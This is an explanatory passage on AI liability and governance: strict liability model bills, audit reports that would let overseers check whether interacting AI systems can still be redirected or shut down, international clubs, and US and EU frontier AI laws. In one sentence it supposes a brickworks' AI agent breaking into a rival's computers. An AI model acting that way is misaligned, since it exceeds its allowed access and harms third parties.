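The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model bill for American states. It would make companies that build the most capable AI models strictly liable for catastrophes, and victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The bill would also void contracts that passed the cost to somebody else.

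Critics say strict liability would discourage innovation. One reply, in a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, is that strict liability only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. That is a good reply if developers also receive most of the benefit from their models. If users keep most of the benefit, as they do with many useful inventions, a developer that pays for all the harm may hold back a model that would have done more good than harm.

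### Watching many firms at once

Ten firms could sell 99% of their output to one another and still each pass an audit. Each firm's records would show ordinary business customers, and the pattern would be visible only in their combined records. *TASRA* therefore proposes that companies file auditable reports on their use of computing and communications, as they already do for money and controlled substances. One or more institutions would then examine how the companies' systems interact worldwide and assess whether people could still redirect them or shut them down.

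*TASRA* cites thresholds that Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, suggested to a Senate committee in 2023. They include clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips and models with more than 100 billion parameters. These thresholds would identify companies that train large models, but a firm that rents a model might stay below all of them. A regulator trying to find a closed loop of firms would do better to check who buys from whom.

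Critch and Russell leave open whether the public, governments or a professional body should see the reports. Wide access would expose trade secrets and could help firms fix prices. Collecting the data would also take time. In 2012, after the flash crash, American regulators ordered a single record of all share orders, and the industry took more than a decade to complete it.

Oversight can reveal a harmful race between firms, but to end the race, the firms must change together. If five of the ten firms in the automation example agreed to maximise their joint profit, they would automate 52.5% of jobs, while the other five would stay at 66.5%. Members could secretly automate as much as the other five, because rivals can't see inside one another's businesses. Competition law may also forbid the agreement. A law could instead bind every firm. For example, if it required every automated company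 to hold monthly board meetings, inspectors could enforce it and no firm would fall behind its rivals by complying.

Countries face the same temptation to leave the effort to others. Suppose each of ten countries can adopt a rule that costs it 6 and benefits every country, including itself, by 1. If all ten adopt it, each has a net gain of 4, but a country that stays out while the other nine adopt it gains 9. If every country reasons this way, none adopts the rule. For climate policy, the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015 a club whose members put tariffs on outsiders. In this example, a tariff that cost an outsider more than 5 would make joining worthwhile.

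The treaty that protects the ozone layer restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and nearly every country joined. Ozone was an easier case because a few companies made most of the harmful chemicals and soon had substitutes. In 2026, the European Union began applying a carbon charge to imported steel, cement and some other goods. A large group of countries would have to start either method, and neither would restrain a closed loop that had already formed.

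### The law in December 2026

Most new American AI laws apply to frontier developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging agreement that these companies should write and publish safety frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the companies' duties in three states.

| State law | In effect from | Main duties for large developers |
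|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so the fine alone may deter little.

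Congress has not passed a comparable law. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The bill would include civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and would let states adopt stricter rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that a separate draft, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

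Liability matters partly because audits are immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the audits and risk evaluations in OpenAI's proposed framework for federal law relied on methods that don't yet exist. A victim can sue over an injury before those methods exist, although the court will still need evidence of what caused the injury.

These developer rules would do little to constrain an automated brickworks that rents its software. The brickworks trains no frontier model, so it has no framework to publish. The SAFE AI Act might let a rival sue the developer if the brickworks' agent broke into the rival's computers. But that provision covers unintended actions, so it would not help the neighbours if the agent followed its owner's instructions and covered the street in dust within legal limits. The Future of Life Institute's second model bill could apply more widely.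 It treats frontier models as products and allows victims to recover the full amount from any liable party in the chain, which could include a firm that uses the model.

For now, an automated brickworks has to obey the same environmental, accounting, safety and competition laws as any other firm. In Europe, a revised product liability directive that treats software as a product is due to cover goods sold from 9 December 2026. But the European Commission has withdrawn its separate proposal on AI liability, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports renewed calls to replace it. The EU's AI Act also places some duties on firms that merely use AI, such as human oversight of software that screens job applicants. Those duties have been postponed until December 2027 at the earliest (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

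Offences that require intention remain hard to apply when only software made the decision. A court could ask whether a human who did what the software did would have broken the law. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues for giving agents duties of their own instead, because they may reason and act too differently from people for the comparison to work. A court could then find that the software had breached its duty even if no person had done wrong. But an agent with no money of its own can't compensate anyone, so the law would still have to name a person or company to pay.
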